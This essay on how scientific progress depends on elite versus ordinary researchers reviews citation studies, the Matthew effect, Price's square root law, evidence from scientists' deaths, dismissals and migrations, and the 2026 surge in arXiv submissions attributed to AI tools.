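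Their model treats a paper's citations as the product of two numbers. One is luck, which they draw for each paper from the same distribution for every scientist. The other, Q, belongs to the scientist and stays about the same throughout a career. A scientist with twice the Q gets twice as many citations from equally lucky papers. If cumulative advantage strongly affected the impact of each paper, Q should rise after a success, but in their data it was stable.

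Luck alone can make a few scientists look exceptional. Suppose that 1,000 equally able scientists write ten papers each, and that every paper has a 1 percent chance of becoming a major hit. Each scientist then has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent, chance of writing at least one hit. About 96 scientists will have all of the hits, and about four of them will have two or more. A study would correctly find that less than a tenth of the scientists wrote all of the field's most important papers. But if those 96 had never entered the field, 96 equally able replacements would have had the same chance of writing hits.

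The stability of Q suggests that real scientists are not equal in this way, and that some can expect more citations from every paper they write. But Q is based on citations, so it reflects anything that keeps attracting them, including a famous university, a well-connected supervisor or a popular subject. Two equally able scientists could therefore have different values of Q throughout their careers.

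## Do important advances build on the elite or on the many?

Important papers cite other important papers more often than ordinary papers do, which gives some support to the claim that important advances build on the elite. But citations can't show whether the elite could have done the same work without the people they rarely cite.

The Newton hypothesis holds that advances rest on the work of a small elite. It is named after Isaac Newton's remark that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. The rival Ortega hypothesis, named after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, holds that advances rest on the modest work of many. Dixon's 1972 Spectator column, *Shoddy research*, quotes Ortega's line that experimental science owes much to "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre".

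The name comes from a misreading of Ortega, who thought that geniuses, building mostly on one another, had created a framework for modern science that let people of ordinary ability do useful routine work. He meant this as a complaint about narrow specialists. The hypothesis is worth testing even though he probably didn't hold it.

### Whom 84 physicists cited

*Patterns of Intellectual Influence in Scientific Research* (1970) tested both views on three sets of physics data and concluded that important discoveries depend "almost wholly" on a small number of scientists. The modern debate started with *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), in which Jonathan and Stephen Cole took the most cited paper by each of 84 university physicists and looked up the people it cited. The main shares in the table come from the blog Nintil, and the last column is calculated from them.

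| Group | Share of the field | Share of the references | References per head, relative to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists at the top nine departments | 21% | 60% | 5.6 times |
| Physicists with at least one award | 26% | 70% | 6.6 times |
| Physicists with more than 60 citations | 8% | 43% | 8.7 times |

All three groups are heavily overrepresented, but "almost wholly" is too strong for these figures. A quarter of all physicists is a rather large elite, and 30 percent of the references still went to people without an award.

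The last row is also partly circular. Heavily cited physicists get a large share of everyone's citations by definition, so a paper picked at random would cite them often too. The Coles found that less successful papers in *Physical Review*, a leading physics journal, also relied mainly on the elite, and they took this as further support for their view. The finding suggests that physicists of every rank used much the same work, but it doesn't show that important papers depend on the elite more than unimportant ones do.

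*A Contribution to the Dispute on the Ortega Hypothesis* (Kretschmer and Müller, 1990) reports that other researchers repeated the test elsewhere. Green found the same pattern in criminology, as did Oromaner in American sociology. Snizek found a weaker version among Dutch physicists and thought it was not enough to reject the Ortega hypothesis completely.

Kretschmer and Müller also examined who cited whom in four journals. In three of them, authors with similar numbers of publications cited one another more often than they would by chance. Kretschmer and Müller link this to a theory from social psychology that members of any ranked group deal mostly with others of their own rank. Eminent scientists may therefore cite one another partly because they deal mostly with one another.

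### Could physics have shrunk without slowing down?

The Coles then asked whether physics would advance just as fast with far fewer physicists. Eighty percent of the articles that *Physical Review* published in 1963 received four or fewer citations in the 1966 Science Citation Index, and 47 percent received one or none. Dixon concluded that many papers "are read by no one else".

But the 1966 index covers only one year of citations. Price estimated that papers average one citation per year, so a paper with one citation in 1966 was fairly normal, and at that rate it would have ten after a decade.

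The Coles recognised that 15 to 20 percent of the work cited in important papers came from outside the elite, but they argued that some scientists have many more "functional equivalents", people who could have done the same work, than others. Murray Gell-Mann, one of the physicists who proposed quarks, would be much harder to replace than someone he cites once. They compared less distinguished scientists to laboratory technicians, who do necessary work that many other people could do.

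This is a reasonable argument about losing one scientist, but it doesn't justify removing many at once. Suppose a discovery in the imaginary battery field depends on a certain measurement, and each qualified researcher has a 10 percent chance of making it in a given year. With 40 such researchers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98.5 percent (1 − 0.9⁴⁰). Halving their number to 20 lowers the chance only to 88 percent, but halving it from ten to five lowers the chance from 65 to 41 percent. A citation to the person who made the measurement doesn't show whether 39 others could have made it or only four.

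A smaller field would also have to keep its best people. The Coles thought it could, because university departments could recognise promising applicants and the elite mostly trained its own successors. Nine universities had awarded doctorates to 69 percent of the members of the US National Academy of Sciences and 80 percent of American Nobel laureates. According to Nintil, relying on the top departments would have roughly halved the number of new physics doctorates.

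The Coles were more careful than Dixon. They called their conclusion tentative, wanted each remaining scientist to have more resources, and worried that some very bright people might choose other careers if science shrank. Stephen Cole's later study of physicists hired in larger and smaller cohorts did not support the idea that science could shrink without harm.

### Comparing important papers with ordinary ones

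A better test is whether important papers rely on earlier important papers more than ordinary papers do. Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, made this comparison for papers published in 2003. Their samples ranged from about 41,000 papers in the social sciences to 367,000 in the physical sciences. They ranked each paper by the citations it received in the five years after publication, then ranked the papers it cited, going back to 1996, in the same way.

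They compared three hypotheses:

- If the Newton hypothesis is right, highly cited papers should cite highly cited work more often than medium-ranked papers do.
- If the Ortega hypothesis is right, highly cited and medium-ranked papers should cite medium-ranked work equally often.
- If advances are a matter of chance, there should be no relation between the rank of a paper and the ranks of the papers it cites. Stephen Turner and Daryl Chubin had proposed this in 1976 as the Ecclesiastes hypothesis.

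In all four fields studied, papers in the top 1 percent cited other top papers more than lower-ranked papers did, while lower-ranked papers cited more medium-ranked work. The differences were large in the life sciences and health sciences, smaller in the physical sciences, and smallest in the social sciences. The social sciences result is very uncertain because only 3 percent of references in that field were to journals in the database, compared with 43 percent in the life sciences and 31 percent in each of the other two fields.

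To check whether authors were simply citing papers that were already famous, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002. Researchers who published in 2003 could not have known how often those papers would later be cited. The results barely changed, which is good evidence that researchers weren't just following citation counts. They could still have been following reputations, since they knew who had written the 2002 papers.

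The influence could also run in the other direction. Bornmann and colleagues counted citations to the 2002 papers from 2003 to 2007, so the counts include citations made after the 2003 papers appeared. If a 2003 paper drew wide attention, its readers might look up its references and cite them too, which could push those references into the top 1 percent. Large research programmes that cite their own work could add to the effect, and the researchers could not reliably remove such self-citations.

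The test also holds the Ortega hypothesis to a strange standard. Suppose 40 percent of the references in top papers are to top work and 30 percent are to medium-ranked work, while in ordinary papers the shares are 20 and 50 percent. The Newton hypothesis would pass the test, even though top papers still draw 30 percent of their references from medium-ranked work.

Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that top papers cited a notable amount of medium-ranked work, and that nobody knows whether their authors could have managed without it. They still suggest that concentrating money on scientists who have already published top papers would be practical, especially in the life and health sciences. Reference lists aren't enough to support that recommendation, because they don't show what happens when the other scientists lose their funding.

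### What reference lists leave out

A more basic objection is that scientists don't cite most of what influences them. MacRoberts and MacRoberts (1986), in *Quantitative measures of communication in science*, found that very little of the influence on the papers they examined appeared in the references. Kretschmer and Müller quote the MacRobertses' estimate of about 15 percent. MacRoberts and MacRoberts (1987), in *Testing the Ortega hypothesis*, dismissed the results of the Coles and their followers as artefacts and recommended suspending any policy based on those results.

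Some influences disappear from citation counts because later authors cite a summary instead of the work behind it. Suppose ten obscure groups each measure one battery material, and a well-known professor cites them all in a paper that combines their results in a chart. A hundred later papers use the chart and cite only the professor. The professor's paper then has 100 of the 110 citations, or 91 percent, and each group's paper has one. If the later authors had also cited all ten groups, the professor's share would have been 9 percent (100 of 1,110), even though the research was the same.

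Missing references distort the elite's share only if authors leave out some people more than others. If authors left out 85 percent of their influences at random, the share would stay about the same. But suppose half of 100 influences come from the elite and half from everyone else. If authors cite 24 percent of the elite influences but only 6 percent of the others, they cite 12 from the elite and 3 from everyone else. The elite then appears to account for 80 percent of the influence, when its real share is 50 percent.

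The size of this bias was still in dispute a decade later. In *Validation of Citation Analysis*, MacRoberts (1997) describes exchanging letters with Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index. By this account, Garfield agreed that scientists don't cite all their influences and that individual authors are biased, but thought the biases were random. MacRoberts thought they were systematic, because authors use citations to persuade their readers. Garfield also sided with Ortega against the Coles, even though their case rested on his index.

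In *Testing the Ortega hypothesis*, Cole and Cole (1987) defended their work in the same volume of *Scientometrics* as the MacRobertses' attack. In an earlier letter, they had sorted the criticisms into two kinds: that citations are a poor measure of quality, and that the data don't justify their conclusions about the size of science. Their 1972 argument about functional equivalents partly answers the problem of missing references, because even if an uncited person did something essential, science might not have needed that person in particular. But this works only if uncited contributors are easy to replace, and the Coles had no measurements of that.

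Complete references could also make the elite look more important. Biologists often mention PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, without citing the paper that introduced it. The blog Nintil argues that citations would be even more concentrated if they cited it every time. It also questions whether modern papers omit as much as the MacRobertses claim. But it gives no count of the missing references, and the PCR example shows only that some of them are to famous work.

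### Are famous authors cited because they are famous?

Robert Merton called the tendency of well-known scientists to get more credit than unknown ones for equally good work the "Matthew effect". It is one form of cumulative advantage. If the effect is strong, the elite's large share of references may partly reflect its fame. Luck could then produce the pattern that Bornmann and colleagues found. If it made a few scientists famous and their fame attracted citations, top papers would end up citing top papers.

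The Coles tried to rule this out with Nobel laureates in physics. Those who won between 1957 and 1961 averaged 42 citations in the 1961 index, while those who would win in the next few years averaged 62. The prize therefore couldn't explain why laureates were cited so much. But the future laureates were different people with different discoveries, and many were probably already well known.

In *Matthew* (2012), Azoulay, Stuart and Wang designed a much better test. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research, appoints established life scientists as investigators, which brings them prestige as well as money. The money could improve their later papers but not those already published, so if citations to the older papers rise after the appointment, the likely cause is the author's new status.

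The researchers matched 3,636 papers by future investigators with 3,636 papers by scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The two papers in each pair appeared in the same journal in the same year, had similar numbers of authors, and listed the future investigator or prizewinner in the same position. They had also received citations at nearly the same rate until the year before the investigator's appointment. The researchers removed self-citations and followed the pairs for up to ten years after the appointment.

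Papers that were at least two years old at the time of the appointment showed no clear increase in citations. Papers from the year before the appointment received about three more citations than their matches in the first year after it. This advantage then shrank but did not disappear. Over ten years it came to 24 extra citations, compared with an average of 68 for the matched papers. That 35 percent gain is enough to move a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile.

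The average difference across all the papers was much smaller. Between the year before the appointment and the tenth year after it, the investigators' papers gained about 39.6 citations each and the matched papers about 35.7, a difference of 11 percent. MIT News' *How the Matthew Effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity* reports a similar figure of 12 percent. The newest papers made up only 15 percent of the sample but seem to account for nearly all of the difference, since 549 papers with 24 extra citations each add about 3.6 to the average of all 3,636.

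Status mattered most when readers had little else to judge a paper by. The effect was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals, and also larger for papers on new topics and for younger or less cited scientists. This helps explain why older papers gained so little, since other scientists had already had time to judge them.

Other evidence suggests that fame attracts attention. Azoulay and colleagues describe a study by Simcoe and Waguespack of proposals for internet standards, in which the abbreviation "et al." sometimes hid authors' names at random. People were less likely to download a proposal when "et al." hid a prominent name than when it hid an obscure one. But more fame doesn't always bring more citations. Li and colleagues, whose 2020 study Nintil summarises, found that laureates' citations per paper fell by about 11 percent after they won the Nobel Prize and later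 recovered.

A boost of 11 or even 35 percent is far too small to explain the gaps in the Coles' table, where the favoured groups received between 5.6 and 8.7 times as many references per head. But Azoulay and colleagues compared distinguished scientists with each other, and going from unknown to well known might make a much bigger difference. They also deliberately left out the money, students and equipment that come with status, which they consider the main way advantage accumulates. So their results suggest that most of the elite's citations aren't a direct reward for fame, but an early reputation may still have given some scientists the means to do better work.

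### Who could have been replaced?

Even without omissions or favouritism, citations would record only who used whose work, not whether someone else could have done it. An obscure chemist may get no citation at all for a failed experiment that persuaded a famous author to try something else, or for training a student who later joined that author's laboratory.

It is just as hard to tell from citations how replaceable famous scientists are. The Coles chose Gell-Mann as their example of a scientist who would be difficult to replace, but George Zweig independently proposed what we now call quarks in 1964, the same year Gell-Mann did. The Coles accepted that other scientists would eventually duplicate anyone's discoveries. The speed of science depends on how long that would take, and the best evidence comes from fields that suddenly lost or gained scientists.

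## What happens to progress when scientists are added or removed?

As the number of scientists has grown, the newcomers have done useful work, though the average ability of researchers seems to have fallen. Losing a star scientist hurts their collaborators much more than it hurts the field.

### If good scientists grow as the square root

Price held that the number of good scientists grows only as the square root of the number of all scientists, according to a June 1963 review of *Little Science, Big Science* in The New York Review of Books.

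Price's square root law implies that the number of good scientists grows more slowly than the total number, if the few authors who write half of the papers are also the good ones. Author counts contradict that law, but the number of good scientists could still grow slowly if most of the ablest people are already in science, because each expansion would have to recruit from the rest.

If N is the number of scientists, G the number of good ones and k a constant, then

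G = k · √N,

and G grows at half the rate of N. When the total grows by 5 percent a year, the number of good scientists grows by about 2.5 percent (√1.05 ≈ 1.025). The total doubles in 14 years and the number of good scientists in 28. The imaginary battery field, which doubled every fifteen years, shows how far this diverges from growth in proportion:

| Year | Researchers | Good ones, in proportion | Good ones, as the square root |
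|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 32 | 32 |
| 15 | 2,000 | 63 | 45 |
| 30 | 4,000 | 126 | 63 |
| 45 | 8,000 | 253 | 89 |

Price also thought that the cost of research rises as the square of the number of scientists. Tripling the number of good scientists would then take nine times as many scientists and 81 times as much money. The United States was spending 2 to 3 percent of its national product on research, so this would have cost roughly twice its entire national product.

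### Physicists hired in a boom and a slump

The square root rule predicts that the share of good scientists falls when hiring rises. If a cohort of recruits doubles and the number of good ones grows only as the square root of the cohort's size, the share of good recruits drops by 29 percent, for example from 50 to 35 percent.

Hiring in American physics rose sharply in the early 1960s and then fell sharply, which made it possible to test how the number of scientists affects progress. Cole and Meyer (1985), in *Little science, big science revisited*, counted the new assistant professors that doctorate-granting departments appointed each year between 1963 and 1975. For each cohort, they calculated the share whose published work was cited at least once within three years of appointment. According to Nintil, they used only two leading physics journals that had existed since 1963, because new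 journals would have raised the number of citations over time.

The share stayed about the same whether departments were hiring many people or few. Cole and Meyer concluded that the number of scientists able to contribute rises in proportion to the number who enter. They said this contradicted both Price and the Coles' 1972 paper, which had suggested that physics could shrink without slowing down. Stephen Cole co-wrote the 1972 paper, so he was rejecting his own earlier idea.

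One citation in three years is a low bar, though. Suppose a cohort of 100 contains five brilliant physicists and 45 competent ones who get cited, and a cohort of 200 contains five brilliant physicists and 95 competent ones who get cited. Half of each cohort is cited, even though the larger one has no more brilliant physicists. The bar may also get lower as the field grows, because more physicists write more papers with more references, which gives a newcomer of a given ability a better chance of being cited. The study is therefore good evidence about competent researchers but weak evidence about brilliant ones.

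Nintil quotes the finding that 45 percent of physicists hired between 1963 and 1965 received no citations during the eleven-year period. Only 25 percent received five or more citations to their work from any one of the four periods studied. Physicists whose early work attracted citations were far more likely to do influential work later, but departments saw those early citations only after hiring them. If departments could not tell in advance who would succeed, they had to hire about four people to get one with a substantial record.

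The slump is the more useful half of the test for anyone who wants fewer scientists. With fewer posts to fill, departments could have been choosier, so a larger share of recruits should have succeeded, but the share did not rise. Perhaps departments could not distinguish the best applicants from the good ones, as Nintil suggests. Or some of the best students may have seen how few jobs there were and chosen another career, as the Coles had feared in 1972. In either case, cutting the number of posts would also have cut the number of good physicists.

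### Are researchers less able than they used to be?

Economists have reached a result closer to Price's by looking at pay. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. The current abstract reports a fall of half, based on data up to 2021.

In their model, people differ in how much they gain from college and in their ability at research and at other graduate jobs. They decide whether to go to college and then whether to become researchers, based on what each choice pays and how much they like the work. When college or research becomes more attractive, the people who switch are those who were already close to choosing it. If these marginal recruits are less able than the average researcher, average ability falls as the research sector grows.

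The number of researchers grew about sixfold over the period, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. Most of this growth came from the expansion of colleges. Graduates rose from 10 to 37 percent of workers, while the share of graduates who did research fell from 5.6 to about 3.7 percent. In the model, the fall in researchers' ability comes mainly from colleges admitting a much wider range of people. Stricter selection among graduates offset this slightly, because a smaller share of them went into research.

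Nobody can observe ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings. The spread of researchers' pay has widened since 1960, as it would if the profession had added people of lower ability while keeping the most able. Ekerdt and Wu also compare people who changed jobs with people who stayed, assuming that those who moved were close to the margin between research and other work. In surveys from 2010 to 2015, people who left research had been earning about 8 percent less than researchers who stayed. People who moved into research from other graduate jobs had been earning about 20 percent more than those who stayed in those jobs. Both comparisons suggest that research selects for ability, and that the last people to enter are therefore less able than the average researcher.

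### Why the effect is transitory

If researchers become less able, the estimate of how much harder progress gets should be lower. In the ideas production function, with λ at 1, steady progress at rate g requires research effort to grow at β times g. When ability falls, effort grows more slowly than the number of researchers, so β must be lower than a count of researchers would suggest. In slides from January 2025, Ekerdt and Wu use an example in which technology grows by 1.5 percent a year and population by 1 percent. The growth in effort and the β values below follow from their figures.

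| | Ability constant | Ability falling |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in research effort per year | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| β | 1.72 | 0.93 |
| Long-run growth of technology per year | 0.58% | 1.08% |

The last row assumes that research effort eventually grows only as fast as the population, because the share of people doing research can't rise forever. Technology then grows at 1 percent divided by β. Correcting for ability raises that rate 1.85 times. The extra half a percentage point of growth would double incomes relative to the lower forecast every 138 years.

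Dividing research spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues did, does not remove the problem. If graduates become less able on average, their average wage is lower than it would otherwise be, and dividing by it overstates research effort.

Ekerdt and Wu call the effect transitory because it depends on the share of people who do research. Once that share is constant, each new generation supplies researchers of the same average ability, even if the population keeps growing. The average stops falling but stays at its lower level. Duplicated work, by contrast, can get worse as the number of researchers rises, whatever their share of the population. Long-run growth of 1.08 percent would still be slower than the 1.5 percent in the example, since the number of researchers would no longer be growing faster than the population.

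The size of the fall depends a lot on the model. The data on people changing jobs cover only a few recent years, and Ekerdt and Wu extend the result back to 1960 by assuming that ability follows a particular bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale. They acknowledge in their slides that their assumptions guarantee that abler people are more likely to go to college, so the data determine only how much more likely. That is reasonable today, but in 1960 poverty and discrimination kept many able people out of college, and admitting them would have raised average ability. Pay can also become more unequal because employers reward the same abilities differently, without any change in who does research.

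Other evidence points in the same direction. In a July 2026 supplement, Ekerdt and Wu compare the test scores of two American cohorts first surveyed in 1979 and 1997. Those who became scientists and engineers had lower and more spread-out scores in the later cohort, while the scores of other workers did not shift this way. Ekerdt and Wu also find that inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s got about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. They caution that the later inventors may have been less experienced, or have had more to learn before they could contribute. Akcigit, Pearce and Prato found that the average IQ of new doctoral students in Denmark dropped substantially when the country expanded doctoral enrolment after 2002.

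### How both results can hold

The steady share of cited physicists is compatible with the falling average ability of researchers, partly because the two studies cover different people. The first follows academic physicists over twelve years, and the second follows all American research workers over nearly sixty years, during which college education spread to much of the population. Physics departments in the 1960s may have had plenty of able candidates even if industry as a whole later ran short.

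The share of scientists who contribute can also stay steady while average output falls within a single field. Suppose a department hires four people who produce 20, 2, 0 and 0 useful results. It later hires eight, who produce 20, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Half of each cohort contributes something, so the number of contributors has doubled. But the average has fallen from 5.5 results to 3.25, and total output has risen by only 18 percent. A researcher who counted only contributors would find proportional growth and miss the strongly diminishing returns in total results.

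The figures from pay come close to Price's rule. Six times as many researchers with half the average ability supply about three times as much total ability, while Price's rule would give about 2.4 times as many good scientists, the square root of six. But this doesn't make the square root a law. In Ekerdt and Wu's model, a country that doubled both its population and its number of researchers would double its total research ability, while Price's rule would give it only 41 percent more good scientists.

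### When a star dies

An early death removes a scientist for reasons unrelated to how well the field is doing. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) uses such deaths to study the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. The co-authors' output, weighted by journal quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. That is a considerable loss from one colleague's death, but most of the co-authors' work continued.

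*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the subfields of 452 star life scientists who died prematurely with similar subfields whose stars were still alive. After a star's death, the number of papers by their collaborators fell steeply. The number of papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent on average, according to the working-paper version.

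The additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Many came from scientists new to the subfield, who often tackled its main questions with ideas from elsewhere. These outsiders entered only where the remaining scientists were less hostile to foreign ideas, and a lack of resources or connections kept others out. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

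Whether a subfield grows or shrinks after a star scientist dies depends on what share of its papers the star's collaborators wrote. Suppose they wrote 20 of its 100 papers a year. An 8.6 percent rise in the other 80 adds about seven papers, so the subfield shrinks only if the collaborators' output falls by more than a third.

These results are evidence against the view that a field can't advance without its leading scientist. They don't show that these scientists were dispensable from the start, because most had already made the discoveries that built their subfields, and the outsiders could use them. The newcomers also gave up other work, so other subfields may have lost progress. A study of scientists who died before their main discovery would be a better test, but researchers would have no way to identify them.

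### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing scientists who were Jewish or politically unwelcome from German universities. It removed about 18 percent of mathematics professors, including some of the most famous. Some departments lost many people and others none, which let the economist Fabian Waldinger compare them.

In a working paper version of *Peer Effects in Science*, losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry. But scientists who lost only colleagues from their own department published as much as before, even when those colleagues were outstanding, which suggests that established professors gained little from working near a star.

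Faculty quality mattered much more for students than for colleagues. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in the quality of a mathematics faculty raised a doctoral student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and the chance of later becoming a full professor by 10 points. A study that counts only the output of the colleagues left behind would miss this loss to the next generation.

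Departments also had trouble recovering. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 percent of a department's scientists lowered its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted for decades. Losing 10 percent of its buildings caused a temporary drop of 0.05 standard deviations. Losing stars was especially damaging, partly because they had attracted other good scientists.

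Other countries gained part of what Germany lost. Moser, Voena and Waldinger, in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), studied the chemists who fled to the United States. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields, relative to the fields of other German chemists. The increase came from new inventors whom the émigrés drew into their fields, not from established inventors becoming more productive. So a department may never recover from losing its best scientists even if science as a whole loses much less.

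### Soviet mathematicians in America

More than a thousand mathematicians left the former Soviet Union after it collapsed, and many of the best went to the United States. Soviet mathematicians had worked in partial isolation and were much stronger in some areas than in others. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) therefore compares Americans who worked in the areas where Soviet mathematicians were strong with Americans who did not.

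The Americans in the Soviet specialities published less after the newcomers arrived, although they should have gained the most if ideas from brilliant colleagues make everyone more productive. They were also more likely to move to lower-ranked universities or stop publishing, and less likely to write an exceptionally successful paper. The newcomers' papers roughly replaced those the Americans no longer wrote, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that adding hundreds of excellent mathematicians had raised total output much.

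The likely reason is that the number of posts and the space in leading journals hardly grew. A department that hired a Soviet mathematician usually did so instead of hiring an American. The result therefore reflects how many mathematicians American universities would pay for more than how many could have done good work. Counting papers may also understate the benefit, if the newcomers' papers were better than the ones they displaced.

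*Which Peers Matter?* (2015), a later paper by the same economists, looks at the mathematicians who stayed behind. Losing a strong co-author hurt them, while losing competitors who worked on the same topics helped. The death of a star life scientist has a similar effect, harming the scientist's collaborators and giving others an opportunity.

### How much does a dollar buy from different researchers?

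Sudden losses of scientists are rare, so Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, tried to measure the differences between researchers directly. They used a survey in which professors at about 150 major American universities and research institutions said how much salary they would hypothetically give up for more research money or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for an extra dollar of research funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administration.

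Researchers who expect to achieve more with a dollar should be willing to pay more for it. If one professor would give up 20 cents for a dollar and another would give up 5, and both value results equally, the first expects to achieve four times as much with it. The full model also accounts for differences in how researchers value salary, free time and scientific results.

Within a broad field, a researcher at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. Comparing people in narrower fields and adjusting for other differences reduced the ratio to 29. By this estimate, productivity explains about half of the variation in researchers' output, and money, time and other inputs explain much of the rest.

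More productive researchers already had more resources on average, but the allocation was still far from the best one in the model. Bertolotti and colleagues calculate that redistributing the same total money and research time would raise output by about 160 percent, and that achieving the same gain without redistribution would require about 40 percent more funding. They attribute this surprisingly large effect of extra funding partly to researchers in the model changing how they use their time. Much of the estimated gain therefore depends on how well the model predicts that response.

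They reasonably treat their figures as plausible upper bounds. The survey measures what professors believe about their own productivity, so a mediocre but confident researcher would appear exceptionally productive. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody lost any salary. The estimates correlate with publications, citations and grants, but those may reflect cumulative advantage as well as ability, and the study can't separate the two.

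Even if the ratio of 29 were exact, it would support moving money, not doing without the less productive researchers, since a model that treats each researcher's output as separate leaves out what they contribute to other people's work.

### Who is hard to replace?

Stars appear hard to replace as collaborators and teachers, but much easier to replace as leaders of an established subfield. The lasting losses of 5 to 17 percent among their co-authors are too large to fit the Ortega view that great scientists hardly matter, but much too small to count as a collapse. Ordinary researchers seem easy to replace one at a time. The physics cohorts suggest they are harder to replace when many leave at once, because fewer recruits meant proportionally fewer people whose work anyone used.

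To test the strong elite claim, someone would have to remove most of a field's ordinary researchers, leave its stars with their money and equipment, and see whether discoveries slowed. None of these cases did that. Deaths remove stars and leave ordinary researchers in place, dismissals removed people of every rank, and the slump in physics hiring reduced the number of newcomers before anyone knew which of them would become stars.

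The studies also don't measure how long discoveries are delayed. They count papers, citations, patents and careers. These measures can recover long before someone makes the discovery that a missing scientist would have made. They can also stay low for decades in one department even though a rival elsewhere makes the discovery only a few months late.

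## Has AI changed how fast papers and results appear?

AI has sped up both the posting of papers and the solving of open problems in mathematics, and most of the change came in 2026. Experimental fields have changed much less. The number of extra papers is a poor measure of progress, because AI makes a paper easier to write whether or not it contains a discovery.

### Two bends in arXiv's growth

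The preprint server arXiv has monthly submission counts going back to 1991, so it is a good place to look for a recent change. For decades its submissions grew by about 9 percent a year, faster than the literature as a whole. In September 2026 it received 40,363 submissions, a record at the time and almost twice as many as two years earlier.

Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, looked for the dates when growth changed without assuming in advance when AI should have had an effect. The model fits a line to the logarithm of the monthly count from January 2010 onwards. It also has an offset for each calendar month, because submissions follow a seasonal pattern, and a term for the number of weekdays. The line can bend at certain dates, or knots. Two fixed knots, in April 2020 and April 2021, absorb the surge of papers during the pandemic and the correction that followed. Contaldi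 then tried further knots in every possible month and scored each version with the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + p · ln n,

where n is the number of months, RSS is the sum of the squared gaps between the model and the data, and p is the number of parameters. Lower is better, and the last term penalises extra knots. With 201 months, each extra parameter has to improve the fit by more than 5.3 points (ln 201) to be worth adding.

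Adding one knot after the pandemic lowered the score by 83, which requires the squared error to fall by more than a third. Adding a second lowered it by another 41. Adding a third knot anywhere between January 2023 and November 2025 made the score worse. With two knots, growth speeds up in mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out, and again between December 2025 and February 2026, shortly after AI companies released models that could work on long tasks with little supervision. Neighbouring months tend to fall on the same side of the fitted line, so they contain less information than independent months would. Adjusting for this shrinks the two improvements to 52 and 25, which are still large.

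Contaldi next separated papers with a computer science listing from those without one. Until November 2025, the number of computer science papers grew by 24 percent a year and the number of other papers by 8 percent, about arXiv's usual rate. The faster growth after 2022 therefore came from the boom in AI research, and chatbots had no visible effect on the number of papers in other fields. But from December 2025 to September 2026, the number of papers without a computer science listing was 17 percent above its trend.

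| Field | Trend growth per year, 2022–2025 | Above or below trend, Dec 2025–Sep 2026 | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7% | +27% | 6% | 44% |
| Quantum physics | 12% | +18% | 13% | 34% |
| Condensed matter | 6% | +12% | 9% | 17% |
| Astrophysics | 8% | +9% | 12% | 14% |
| Quantitative biology | 14% | −12% | 20% | −3% |
| Computer science | 24% | +6% | 24% | 33% |

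The last two columns compare January through September with the same months of the previous year. Every row except computer science excludes papers also listed under computer science.

The method can date a change in growth but can't identify its cause. Contaldi infers the cause from the timing and the pattern across fields, and acknowledges that an unrelated change affecting theoretical fields in early 2026 would look similar. The timing also fits less well in some fields. Growth changed in astrophysics in September 2024, in economics in December 2024 and in statistics in May 2025, all before the new models appeared.

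Computer science is an awkward comparison group because its researchers also had the new AI tools. Its papers grew faster in 2026 than those of the other fields combined, but they were already growing quickly. If the boom in AI research was fading while AI tools raised everyone's output, the two effects could have masked each other. Research on language shows some sign of this, with submissions falling 21 percent below a trend of 44 percent annual growth.

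### Who wrote the extra papers?

Mathematics grew the most. Mathematicians posted 3,945 papers without a computer science listing in September 2025 and 8,203 a year later. Contaldi split this growth into contributions from the number of authors, papers per author and authors per paper, using a logarithmic scale so that the three add up to the total.

| Mathematics on arXiv | September 2025 | September 2026 | Share of the growth |
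|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct authors | 8,267 | 13,536 | 67% |
| Papers per author | 1.11 | 1.27 | 18% |
| Authors per paper | 2.33 | 2.09 | 15% |

Output per author rose 27 percent, from 0.48 papers in the month to 0.61, with credit for each paper divided equally among its authors. The same measure had fallen in computer science over the previous decade and a half.

The 67 percent could come from newcomers, from the same mathematicians working faster, or from both. Most mathematicians post nothing in a given month, so anyone who starts posting more often also appears in more months. Suppose 10,000 mathematicians each post two solo papers a year at random times. About 1,535 of them will appear in any one month. If they all switch to four papers a year, about 2,835 will appear. The number of distinct authors has risen by 85 percent although nobody has joined the field, and Contaldi's method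 would attribute 88 percent of the growth in papers to that rise. The split does show that the increase is spread across many authors.

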